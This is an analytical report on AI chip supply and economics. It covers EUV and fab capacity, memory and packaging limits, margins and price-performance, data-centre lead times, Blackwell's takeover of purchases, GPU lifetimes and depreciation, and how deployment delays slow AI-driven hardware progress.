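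machines per year = machines in the clean rooms × 52 ÷ weeks per machine

Going from 22 weeks to 15.5 therefore raises output by 42%, provided that suppliers deliver enough parts.

ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year and would raise that by 30% for 2027. It was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that by October, ASML expected these plans to fall short of demand in both years, and some customers were already interested in machines for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist points out that such interest is not an order and customers can still change their forecasts.

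At the peak of the Covid-era shortage, ASML could meet only about half of demand, and Bits&Chips reports that it then created extra capacity to activate in a surge. Chipmakers can also get more from the machines they have by servicing and upgrading them. This work brought ASML €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 28% of its sales.

TSMC was less worried about machines, at least in the summer. Its finance chief said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company planned with its suppliers well in advance and foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. But Park (2026) reported in the Korean-language *TSMC: "No Sign at All of Slowing Chip Demand"* that TSMC described the supply of equipment as still tight in October.

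### Adding memory and packaging

More processor dies are useful only if memory and packaging capacity keep up. If fabs make 50% more processor dies but memory makers supply only 20% more memory, companies can assemble at most 20% more AI chips, unless designers put less memory on each.

Memory makers compete with TSMC for ASML's machines. In 2026 ASML's orders for machines to make memory overtook those for processors and other logic chips for the first time, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron need EUV machines to make the stacked memory in AI chips. They also compete for TSMC's capacity, because some of these stacks sit on a base die that TSMC makes on its 3 nm process.

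The shortage has already spread to other products. TNW reported in July 2026 that AI's demand for memory was making consumer electronics more expensive. Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) lists rising prices for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, among the reasons chipmakers are expanding rapidly and signing long-term supply agreements. High prices give memory makers the money and a reason to build new production lines, but those lines need the same scarce lithography machines.

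TSMC planned to spend 10% to 20% of its $60 to $64 billion capital budget for 2026 on advanced packaging, testing, masks and other items. Packages are also getting larger. Zhang reports that TSMC already makes packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can expose at once, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times as large. A plant that processes a fixed area could make only about 56% as many of the nine-times packages as of the five-times ones, although each would hold more computing power.

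### How scarcity affects price-performance

If demand grows faster than supply, chip companies can charge more, so buyers may get no more computing power per dollar even while the technology improves. Let *m* be the gross margin, the share of the selling price that remains after production costs. Then

FLOP/s per dollar = (FLOP/s ÷ production cost) × (1 − *m*)

Suppose an old chip costs $8,000 to make and sells for $32,000. A new chip is twice as fast and normally costs $10,000 to make.

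| Case | Production cost | Selling price | Gross margin | FLOP/s per dollar of production cost (old chip = 1) | FLOP/s per dollar of selling price (old chip = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chip | $8,000 | $32,000 | 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New chip, same margin | $10,000 | $40,000 | 75% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| New chip, memory costs $3,000 more | $13,000 | $52,000 | 75% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| New chip, severe shortage | $10,000 | $64,000 | 84% | 1.60 | 1.00 |
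| New chip, strong competition | $10,000 | $20,000 | 50% | 1.60 | 3.20 |

In the severe shortage, a 60% improvement in technology does not improve price-performance for buyers. They get that gain when the margin falls back to 75%, perhaps years later and without any new invention. If strong competition then halved the price, their price-performance would double.

A shortage can't cancel improvements in this way for ever. The margin would have to rise from 84% to 90% to cancel a second 60% gain, and eventually buyers would refuse to pay. A shortage can therefore hold price-performance back for several years without changing its long-run growth.

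Epoch AI's figures price Google's chips close to cost, which raises their scores. By the same arithmetic, if Google sold the TPU v6e at four times its cost, the chip's score would fall from 5.9 to 1.5, below the 2.3 of Nvidia's GB300.

Prices in 2025 suggest that Nvidia had a lot of market power. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. To match the GB300's price-performance, Nvidia would have had to charge about $11,000 for an H100 in 2025, or about $17,000 if the GB300 is rated on 8-bit rather than 4-bit arithmetic. Buyers still spent $6 billion on H100s and the closely related H200s in the second quarter of 2025. Many probably couldn't get enough Blackwell chips, though others may have wanted chips that fitted their existing servers and software. By the fourth quarter, spending on H100s and H200s had fallen to $0.6 billion.

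Epoch AI's series would probably miss a price rise caused by scarcity, because it gives every chip except the H100 and H200 a single price for all quarters. It also leaves out rental rates, which a shortage can raise even for chips installed years earlier.

TSMC's gross margin rose from about 62% at the end of 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 66.4% in the third. For each dollar of production cost, TSMC therefore received $3.10 in the second quarter, compared with $2.65 half a year earlier. TSMC attributed the rise mainly to lower costs and fuller use of its fabs, along with a favourable exchange rate early in the year. This suggests that the company kept much of the savings, though it doesn't prove that TSMC raised prices because of the shortage.

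GPU buyers would hardly notice a small rise in wafer prices, because wafers account for so little of a GPU's price. New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years* reports that some analysts expected wafer prices to rise 3% to 5% in 2026, and perhaps more than 10% at American fabs. TSMC could ask for much more, though. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain saw TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly in October.

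The shortage may last for some time. According to Park, TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year, and TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. AI chip production has grown much faster, partly by displacing other products. But high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and server processors, already brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, giving high-performance computing all of TSMC's remaining capacity would increase its production by only about half. After that, more computing power would have to come from new fabs, higher yields or better designs.

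### From shipment to use

After packaging, a chip may still wait months for a place to run. Nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, so the data centre needs enough cooling as well as enough power. Technicians then have to install the servers, connect thousands of them into one network and find the faulty parts.

A Rubin die draws about a kilowatt, not counting cooling and other equipment. By the earlier estimate, Nvidia sold perhaps 800,000 of them in the quarter to October 2026, which together need about 0.8 gigawatts. If a data centre takes two years to build, supplying that many dies every quarter requires more than six gigawatts of data centres to be under construction at any time.

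Construction times vary widely. In 2025, Epoch AI put the typical lead time for a data centre with hundreds of thousands of GPUs at one to two years. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. The builder Crusoe aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts in Abilene, Texas, two years after construction began. Meta expected its Hyperion cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts to take four to five years, until late 2029 or 2030. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

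These delays reduce how much computation a company gets for its money, though they don't change the price-performance of the chips it buys. If a chip is useful for four years after purchase and spends the first six months in storage, it delivers 12.5% fewer FLOP per dollar. The buyer also loses by paying too early, since average price-performance, growing 49% a year, rises by 22% in six months.

In late 2026, TSMC considered chips a tighter constraint than power. Park reports that the company checks its customers' finances, data-centre construction and electricity supply when it plans capacity, and that it sent a team to the United States to look at power and construction. TSMC concluded that demand still exceeded supply. Chip shares were falling that day, which gave the company a reason to be reassuring, but it would also bear much of the loss if it built too many fabs.

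### Epoch AI's lead-time estimate

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in computing power would soon slow down because larger investments take longer to carry out:

| Main constraint | One laboratory's investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
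| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a fab substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI concludes that lead times grow by about a year with each tenfold increase in scale. OpenAI probably had a little over $15 billion worth of computing power at the time, and that amount had been growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. That trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects one around 2035 because of longer lead times.

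The five-year difference may seem too large, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. It comes from the assumption that investors wait to see what one round of investment earns before they pay for the next, so the delays add up. A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. Suppose that OpenAI starts with $15 billion in mid-2025 and multiplies its computing power by 2.2 in each round. The first round takes a year. Because 2.2 is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, each later round takes about four months longer than the one before:

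| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | Early 2032 |
| 8 months | Mid-2033 |
| 12 months | Late 2034 |

The exact figure matters, and Epoch AI's article is inconsistent about it. Most of the article uses a year per tenfold increase, but near the end it says the increase could plausibly be 4 months "instead of 8 months".

The result depends even more on whether investors wait until one round is running before committing to the next. If they don't, the extra lead time counts only once. At a year per tenfold increase, that adds 1.8 years, and the trillion-dollar cluster arrives in the second half of 2032.

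Companies' actions since then suggest that many of them don't wait. TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026, and ASML had almost sold out its EUV machines for 2027 by July. These companies are building for customers whose current data centres have not yet proved worthwhile. But TSMC can sell the capacity to many customers, so it takes less risk than a laboratory that commits a trillion dollars to one cluster.

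Spending has not slowed steadily either. According to Epoch AI's chip data, purchases were about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Annual growth therefore fell from a factor of 3.1 to 1.6, as the argument predicts. But then Nvidia alone made $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter to October 2026, compared with about $60 billion for AI chips of all makes in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but spending clearly kept rising fast.

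Data centres have also grown. When Epoch AI wrote the article, the largest AI supercomputer it knew of was Colossus, at around 300 megawatts. By September 2026, the largest AI data centre in operation was xAI's Colossus 2, at an estimated 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*.

The prediction about fabs, which have the longest lead times, could still be right, because companies made the chips of 2026 mostly with capacity they had planned years earlier. If fab construction slows AI, the effect should be clearest in 2027 and 2028, when TSMC and ASML both expect to fall short of demand. Epoch AI is probably right that larger projects take longer, but its date of 2035 depends on an assumption that has not held in the industry so far.

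### How far companies could compress the schedule

The simplest way to save time is to do steps in parallel. Suppose a building takes 20 months, machines arrive 15 months after the order, and installation takes another 12. A cautious company that orders machines only when the building is finished starts production after 20 + 15 + 12 = 47 months. If it orders them early enough to arrive when the building is finished, production starts after 20 + 12 = 32 months. Companies can also apply for permits before they have funding, and put up empty buildings in advance. An empty building costs only 20% to 40% as much as a complete fab, so this is a fairly cheap way to prepare for demand that may not materialise.

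Robots could shorten construction further. In the example, halving the construction time to 10 months would bring production forward by only 5 months, because the company would then be waiting for machines. To save the full 10 months, it would also have to order the machines 5 months before construction began. The ramp-up would then take another one to two years. Epoch AI calls the effect of robots and AI on these lead times very speculative. But Taiwan, using human workers, already builds fabs much faster than the United States does, so American projects could save many months without new technology.

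Supporters of a crash programme can point to American shipyards in the Second World War, which took 244 days to build the first Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel, and later averaged about 42. Epoch AI mentions that an "AI Manhattan Project" could shorten lead times through political will and enormous spending. Colossus and the second Arizona fab show that ordinary commercial pressure can save months.

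Fabs are harder to speed up than cargo ships, though. Many shipyards could build the same simple design, and new workers could learn to weld quickly. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it depends on specialised suppliers of its own, so a government couldn't create a second maker just by ordering it. A government could waive permits, which might save years in some cases, since American federal environmental reviews took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI.

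A government could more easily remove the limit set by investors' caution. 3DTested reported that in January 2026 Wei said he was "very nervous" about investing $52 to $56 billion that year. TSMC still raised the budget to between $60 and $64 billion in July. The worry has grown since, and an index of American chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Purchase guarantees could protect chipmakers from a collapse in demand, but taxpayers would bear the loss.

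Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, may show how much a rich newcomer can speed up construction. In April, TSMC's Wei responded to the project by saying that there are no shortcuts. By October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run the plant.

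## Replacing older chips in purchases and in the installed stock

When a better chip reaches the market, buyers still have to switch to it, and the chips they bought in earlier years keep running. Nvidia's Blackwell generation went from a fifth to four fifths of worldwide spending on AI chips in one year. After its first four quarters on sale, it made up a little over half of all the AI computing power Nvidia had sold since 2022.

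### How Blackwell took over purchases

The shares below come from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending, in constant 2025 dollars. Hopper includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a slower version that Nvidia made for China.

| Quarter | Total spending | Hopper | Blackwell | Other chips | Average purchased price-performance (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | $32 billion | 81% | 0% | 19% | 1.03 |
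| Q4 2024 | $39 billion | 61% | 20% | 19% | 1.29 |
| Q1 2025 | $42 billion | 31% | 47% | 22% | 1.60 |
| Q2 2025 | $43 billion | 18% | 60% | 21% | 1.96 |
| Q3 2025 | $51 billion | 7% | 72% | 22% | 2.27 |
| Q4 2025 | $60 billion | 1% | 79% | 20% | 2.32 |

Between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, average price-performance rose by a factor of 1.8. Most of this came from buyers switching generations. If spending had shifted among Hopper, Blackwell and other chips as it did, but each group's price-performance had stayed at its late-2024 level, the average would have risen by a factor of 1.44. Improvement within the three groups accounts for the remaining factor of 1.26.

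Even the improvement within Blackwell came from buyers switching products. By the end of 2025, two thirds of the money spent on Blackwell went to the newer GB300, which has a price-performance score of 2.33, against 1.76 for the GB200. The GB200's score barely changed during the year, and only because of the inflation adjustment. A chip's peak speed is fixed once it is on sale, so average price-performance can rise only if prices fall or buyers choose better chips.

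The GB300's score depends on its 4-bit speed. In Epoch AI's sales data, its 8-bit speed is no higher than the GB200's. If the chips were scored at 8 bits, the average would have risen by a factor of about 1.5 over the year instead of 1.8.

Average price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024 because buyers had already made most of the switch from the A100 to the H100 and H200. These newer chips accounted for nearly half of all spending in the first quarter of 2023 and 86% by the end of that year, and they provided only 27% more computing power per dollar than the A100. Price cuts helped a little after that, but growing sales of the H20, which scores about 0.3, offset part of the gain.

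Blackwell then offered nearly twice as much computing power per dollar as the H100, and almost nobody owned a Blackwell chip yet. Average computing power per dollar rose by 22% to 25% in each of the next three quarters, a pace that would more than double it in a year. It rose by 16% in the third quarter of 2025 and by only about 2% in the fourth, when nearly all Hopper buyers had already switched to Blackwell.

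The overall trend of 49% a year is therefore an average of long flat periods and short jumps. The next jump has probably begun. Rubin accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its first quarter. Blackwell accounted for about 25% of spending on Nvidia's AI chips in its first quarter and 60% in the next. If Rubin follows a similar path, it will account for most of Nvidia's sales by spring 2027.

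### From purchases to the installed stock

The stock of chips in use changes more slowly than purchases because each quarter's sales are only part of the stock. The difference depends mainly on how fast sales are growing.

Suppose that companies have been buying computing power at a rate that grows continuously by g per year, and that annual sales have reached S. Everything sold so far then adds up to S ÷ g. At that moment, all production switches to a design with k times as much computing power per dollar. The same spending now buys k times as much, so after t years the new chips add up to k × S × (e^(gt) − 1) ÷ g. If nobody retires any chips, the new design's share of all installed computing power is

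share = k(e^(gt) − 1) ÷ (1 + k(e^(gt) − 1))

The share reaches one half when k(e^(gt) − 1) = 1, which happens after

t = ln(1 + 1/k) ÷ g

If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, g is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If they double every three years, g is 0.23.

| Growth in sales of computing power | New design no better per dollar (k = 1) | New design twice as good (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 5 months |
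| Doubling every three years | 3 years | 1 year 9 months |

When sales grow fast, a new design can make up half the installed stock within months, because most existing chips are recent. At 2.5-fold annual growth, 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old. If sales double every three years, only 21% is less than a year old.

The five-month figure is slightly too low. Part of the 2.5-fold growth comes from chips getting better, so combining it with k = 2 counts some of the improvement twice. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 leaves about 1.7-fold annual growth from spending. If sales grow at that rate after the switch, the new design takes about six months to reach half the stock.

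Installed price-performance takes longer to catch up. Let u = e^(gt) − 1 be spending since the switch, as a multiple of all earlier spending. Installed price-performance has then risen by a factor of

(1 + k × u) ÷ (1 + u)

A chip design with twice the performance per dollar raises the average price-performance of installed chips by 60% after a year if sales grow 2.5-fold annually, but by only 21% if sales double every three years.

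### How fast sales are growing

The figure of 2.5-fold a year is the growth since 2024 in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. It comes from Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, sales grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, new chips would make up half the stock in less than five months even if they were no better than the old ones.

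Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The data end before Nvidia recorded any revenue from Rubin, so a slowdown could be the usual lull between chip generations. Google's chips are evidence against a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That was twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter, and nearly as much as that of all the Blackwell chips Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025.

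Spending on AI chips tripled in 2024, while the average dollar bought only 23% more performance than in 2023. In 2025, spending grew by a factor of 1.6 and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, better chips therefore contributed about 15% of the growth in computing power sold in 2024 and more than half in 2025. Future sales are harder to predict as a result, because much of the recent growth came from a switch to Blackwell that buyers can make only once.

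Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist would take roughly 12 months. They assume that the number of chips doubles as fast as Nvidia's revenue from them, which had been doubling about once a year. Their reasoning is sound because, when sales grow exponentially, matching all previous sales takes one doubling time. With the newer figure for computing power, the estimate is nine months.

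Davidson and colleagues also write that factories can start making a new chip design within weeks. Even if they can, the first chips arrive only about half a year after production starts, as in the earlier example, so matching the existing stock would take 15 to 18 months from the start of production, not 9 to 12.

### How earlier generations spread

Epoch AI estimated each generation's share of the computing power of all working Nvidia AI chips from 2017 to 2024. Ampere, the A100's generation, first appeared in the second quarter of 2020 with 4% and reached 49% a year later. Hopper had 3% in the first quarter of 2023 and 49% in the first quarter of 2024. Each generation passed half in the quarter after it reached 49%.

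The total grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, so the formula gives 10 months for k = 1 and about 6 for k = 2. The actual transitions took 12 to 15 months because production did not switch all at once. Epoch AI had direct data on only about a fifth of the chips and estimated the rest from Nvidia's revenue, so the shares for any single quarter are uncertain.

Ampere's share of Nvidia's installed computing power fell from 87% at the end of 2022 to 21% two years later. It fell because buyers added so many newer chips, not because they removed the old ones. The computing power of the Ampere chips in use rose by about a tenth over the same period.

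Blackwell spread slightly faster. By the end of June 2025, it made up 42% of all the computing power Nvidia had sold since 2022, and by the end of September it made up 54%. These shares come from adding up the quarterly sales in Epoch AI's chip data, measured in 8-bit arithmetic. Sales began in the last quarter of 2024, so Blackwell passed half after nine to twelve months. Across all the major designers, its share in September was lower, at 35%, because Google and Amazon mostly install their own chips.

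These Blackwell figures are for sales, and chips take time to install. Epoch AI assumes about three months between a sale and first use, which it describes as a loose estimate. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the last three months account for a fifth of everything ever sold, so this delay can mean that the newest fifth of the world's AI computing power is not yet in use at any given time.

Measuring capacity by peak arithmetic may also understate the share of useful capacity that comes from new chips. If the growth figures in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* count all chips sold to date, chips sold in the latest year provided 78% of the capacity to run AI agents but only 62% of the peak arithmetic capacity.

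### Training runs and individual companies

A laboratory can use a new generation of chips for its biggest projects long before that generation makes up most of the world's stock. Davidson and colleagues note that a frontier training run could get its new chips in less than 12 months if a larger share of new chips went to training. For example, if a run needs a tenth of the existing stock's computing power, sales grow 2.5-fold a year, and the new design is twice as good, factories would ship enough chips for the run in about three weeks. But the laboratory would have to get all of those chips and install them together.

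The best available price-performance is therefore more relevant to the next big training run, while installed price-performance matters more for the total computation that companies can use to run experiments and models.

New chips can also make up a larger share of one company's computing power than of the world's. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing power grew about fourfold each year. At least three quarters of its computing power at the end of 2025 was therefore less than a year old, compared with two thirds for the world. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, which keep the same chips in its fleet for several years.

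### How long chips keep working

AI chips usually keep working for longer than their owners want to use them. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026 after about nine years. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years, and both clouds dropped the older K80 after about seven years. None of these retirements happened because the chips had stopped working.

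The much higher failure rate of 9% a year that people often repeat counts interruptions to training, not chips replaced. While Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, which is about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips. Zeoli points out that most memory errors need only a restart. On Delta, a supercomputer at the American research centre NCSA, technicians replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year.

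At 0.82% a year, 95% of chips would still be working after six years, compared with 57% at 9% a year. The Delta data cover only six replacements, of which about two were H100s over less than five months, so the H100's true rate could easily be a few times higher. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran nearly 28,000 V100s hard for five and a half years, and only 0.4% had a particular kind of serious memory error. The records from real data centres don't support the claim in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (Sayers, 2026) that constant use, heat and poor maintenance wear GPUs out in one to three years.

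### When it pays to switch a chip off

An owner can't recover the purchase price of an old chip by switching it off, so it makes sense to keep the chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. If an H100 draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $700 a year.

The alternative is to buy new chips. A B200, the GPU in the GB200, costs about $37,000 and does as much 8-bit arithmetic as 2.5 H100s. With the price spread over four years and electricity included, a B200 provides the computing power of one H100 for about $4,100 a year. New computing power would have to become almost six times cheaper before it cost less than the electricity for the same amount from an old chip.

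That takes about four and a half years at 49% a year, and six at 35%. Starting from 2025, owners would have reason to run their H100s until 2030 or 2031, when the oldest will be around eight years old. This roughly agrees with the ages at which the cloud companies retired earlier chips. The example leaves out the costs of staff, repairs and building space, which would shorten the chip's life somewhat.

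A shortage of computing power keeps older chips in use longer. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output, measured in tokens, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. While that lasts, companies will pay for old chips they would otherwise consider too slow.

### Replacing chips to save power

A shortage of electricity can have the opposite effect. If a company can't get more power for a data centre, each new chip has to take the place of old ones. Epoch AI's sales data give these figures for 8-bit arithmetic:

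| Chip | Power | Computing power (H100 = 1) | Computing power per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 W | 2.53 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 W | 2.53 | 1.8 |
| Google TPU v6e | 380 W | 0.93 | 2.4 |

Filling a building with B200s instead of A100s multiplies its computing power by 2.7. Replacing H100s multiplies it by only 1.5.

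Replacing working chips is an expensive way to expand because the company loses the work they were doing. A company that installs a B200 in an empty space pays $37,000 for the work of 2.53 H100s, or about $14,600 per H100 of added work. If it must remove three A100s to free enough power for the B200, it gains the work of only 1.6 H100s, at $23,400 per H100. If it removes H100s instead, it gains only 0.8 of an H100's work, at about $46,000 per H100. A company without spare power might well remove its A100s early, but it would keep its H100s unless it had no other way to grow. Selling the old chips would reduce these costs.

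Rubin makes the H100 a better candidate for removal. By the specifications given earlier, Rubin performs about three times as many bit-operations per watt as an H100, slightly more than the B200's advantage over the A100. But TSMC considered chips scarcer than power in late 2026, and a company that can't get enough chips has little reason to remove working ones.

### The dispute over depreciation

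When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip. Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a $40,000 chip with a four-year life adds $10,000 to each year's expenses. With an eight-year life it adds only $5,000, so reported profits rise even though the chip and its price are the same.

For years, large technology companies lengthened the periods over which they depreciate their equipment. Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Microsoft went from three years in 2020 to six. Amazon also reached six, then cut this to five for some equipment in 2025, while Meta extended the life of some servers to 5.5 years that year. Meta's change reduced its expenses by $2.3 billion over nine months, when its pretax profit was more than $60 billion.

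Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, thinks these lives are far too long. According to the National Law Review, he believes companies replace the hardware every two to three years. He estimates that the big cloud companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2025) reports that another critic puts a GPU's economic life even lower, at one or two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips annually.

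Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years, based on how long the chips last and how heavily customers use them. In November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that better software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal objects that even if old chips still work, the accounting may be wrong or the investment unprofitable.

Resale prices support part of each side's case. Epoch AI assumes that a GPU loses 30% of its price each year, based on anecdotal reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release. The accounts instead write off the same amount every year:

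| Years after purchase | Resale value | Value in the accounts, six-year life | Value in the accounts, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 83% | 67% |
| 2 | 49% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 34% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 24% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Depreciating a chip evenly over six years keeps its book value above its resale price for most of the first five years. If the period is three years, the book value reaches zero while a buyer would still pay a third of the original price. Zeoli similarly argues that the problem is the even spread rather than the six-year life, because a GPU earns most of its money early.

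The 30% is about what one would expect from progress in new chips. If computing power per dollar grows by 49% a year, the price of a fixed amount of computing falls by 33% a year, and an old chip should lose value at about the same rate. A chip can therefore lose most of its value in three years and still be worth running for eight, so Burry may be right about the profits even if hardly anyone discards chips after three years.

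### What a slowdown in sales would do

Chip lifetimes have little effect on turnover while sales are growing fast. If owners retire every chip at age T, the old chips disappear sooner, and the new design makes up half the stock after

t = ln((1 + k) ÷ (k + e^(−gT))) ÷ g

| Growth in sales | k | No retirement | Retirement after 6 years | Retirement after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 1 | 9 months | 9 months | 8 months |
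| 2.5-fold a year | 2 | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Doubling every three years | 1 | 36 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| Doubling every three years | 2 | 21 months | 15 months | 9 months |

When sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old provide only 6% of the computing power ever sold, so whether they still run hardly affects the installed total. Epoch AI assumed that Nvidia chips last five years on average, and its estimate that their installed computing power grew 2.3-fold a year did not change when it tried three or nine years. If sales doubled only every three years, half of the computing power ever sold would be more than three years old, and the disputed chip lifetimes would greatly affect how much computing power the world has.

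Early retirement speeds up turnover in this table partly by shrinking the stock. A company that scraps its old chips has a newer fleet but less computing power, unless it needs their electricity to run better chips.

Chip sales could slow if buyers run short of money. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once it does, they need to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares to keep increasing their purchases. Shorter depreciation lives would lower reported profits without affecting how well the chips work, and lower profits could make investors less willing to fund more purchases.

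If sales stopped growing, turnover would slow only gradually because the stock is so young. After years of 2.5-fold annual growth, all the chips ever sold have as much computing power as 1.1 years of current sales. A new design that was twice as good per dollar, introduced when growth stopped, would still make up half the stock after six or seven months. After three years of flat sales, the stock would equal about four years of sales, and another design with the same improvement would take about two years to reach half.

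## What delays do to growth when AI carries out hardware research

If the AI systems that design better chips also run on those chips, a delay between design and deployment slows the growth of computing power per dollar, because each improvement has to be manufactured before it can help produce the next one. In a simple model with a one-year delay, research that becomes ten times as productive makes computing power per dollar grow only about three times as fast. A fixed delay doesn't slow growth when research doesn't depend on the new chips.

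### How much progress research buys

Davidson's growth model, the Full Takeoff Model, starts from a rule about past research. Each time the world's cumulative spending on hardware research doubled, FLOP per dollar doubled about five times. As a formula,

FLOP per dollar = constant × (cumulative research)^r

where r is the returns to research. To estimate r, Davidson divides the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research spending. His full *Takeoff speeds report* gives these figures, in continuous growth rates:

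| Period | Growth of cumulative research spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Returns to research (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

Davidson uses the GPU figure, 5.2, as his central estimate. The 28% in that row is the 33% yearly growth that Epoch AI found for 470 GPUs, expressed as a continuous rate. The other rows use FLOP per dollar from only three years (1970, 2008 and 2018), so they give little information about the years in between.

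Research gets harder even with returns as high as r = 5.2. At that value, each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes 14% more research than the one before (2^(1/5.2) = 1.14). After ten doublings, the next one takes nearly four times as much research as the first.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb made this difficulty famous in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, as Moore's law describes, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This fits Davidson's estimate well. An 18-fold rise over about 43 years is growth of 6.7% a year, and a doubling every two years is growth of 35% a year, so the returns are 35 ÷ 6.7 = 5.2. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson took his spending data from the same paper.

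The result depends heavily on which research one counts. Davidson counts the whole semiconductor industry, which spent about $70 billion to $80 billion a year on research when he wrote. Nvidia's research spending grew much faster than the industry's, by 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. If Nvidia's research alone had produced the 41% yearly growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for its GPUs (34% as a continuous rate), the returns would be only about 2.4. That is too low, because Nvidia also benefited from research at TSMC, ASML and many other companies. But counting the whole industry probably overstates the returns, because research on AI chips has grown faster than the total. Davidson thinks the narrower count is more relevant in the short run, when companies can adapt chips on existing nodes to AI, and the broader one in the long run, when they need new kinds of hardware.

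In 2023 the model predicted that growth would slow during the 2020s, with FLOP per dollar doubling about every three years until companies invested more. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled about every 2.5 years across chip generations, and every 1.7 years for the average chip bought between 2023 and 2025. By this rough comparison, the prediction was somewhat too pessimistic, perhaps because investment in AI chips surged almost immediately.

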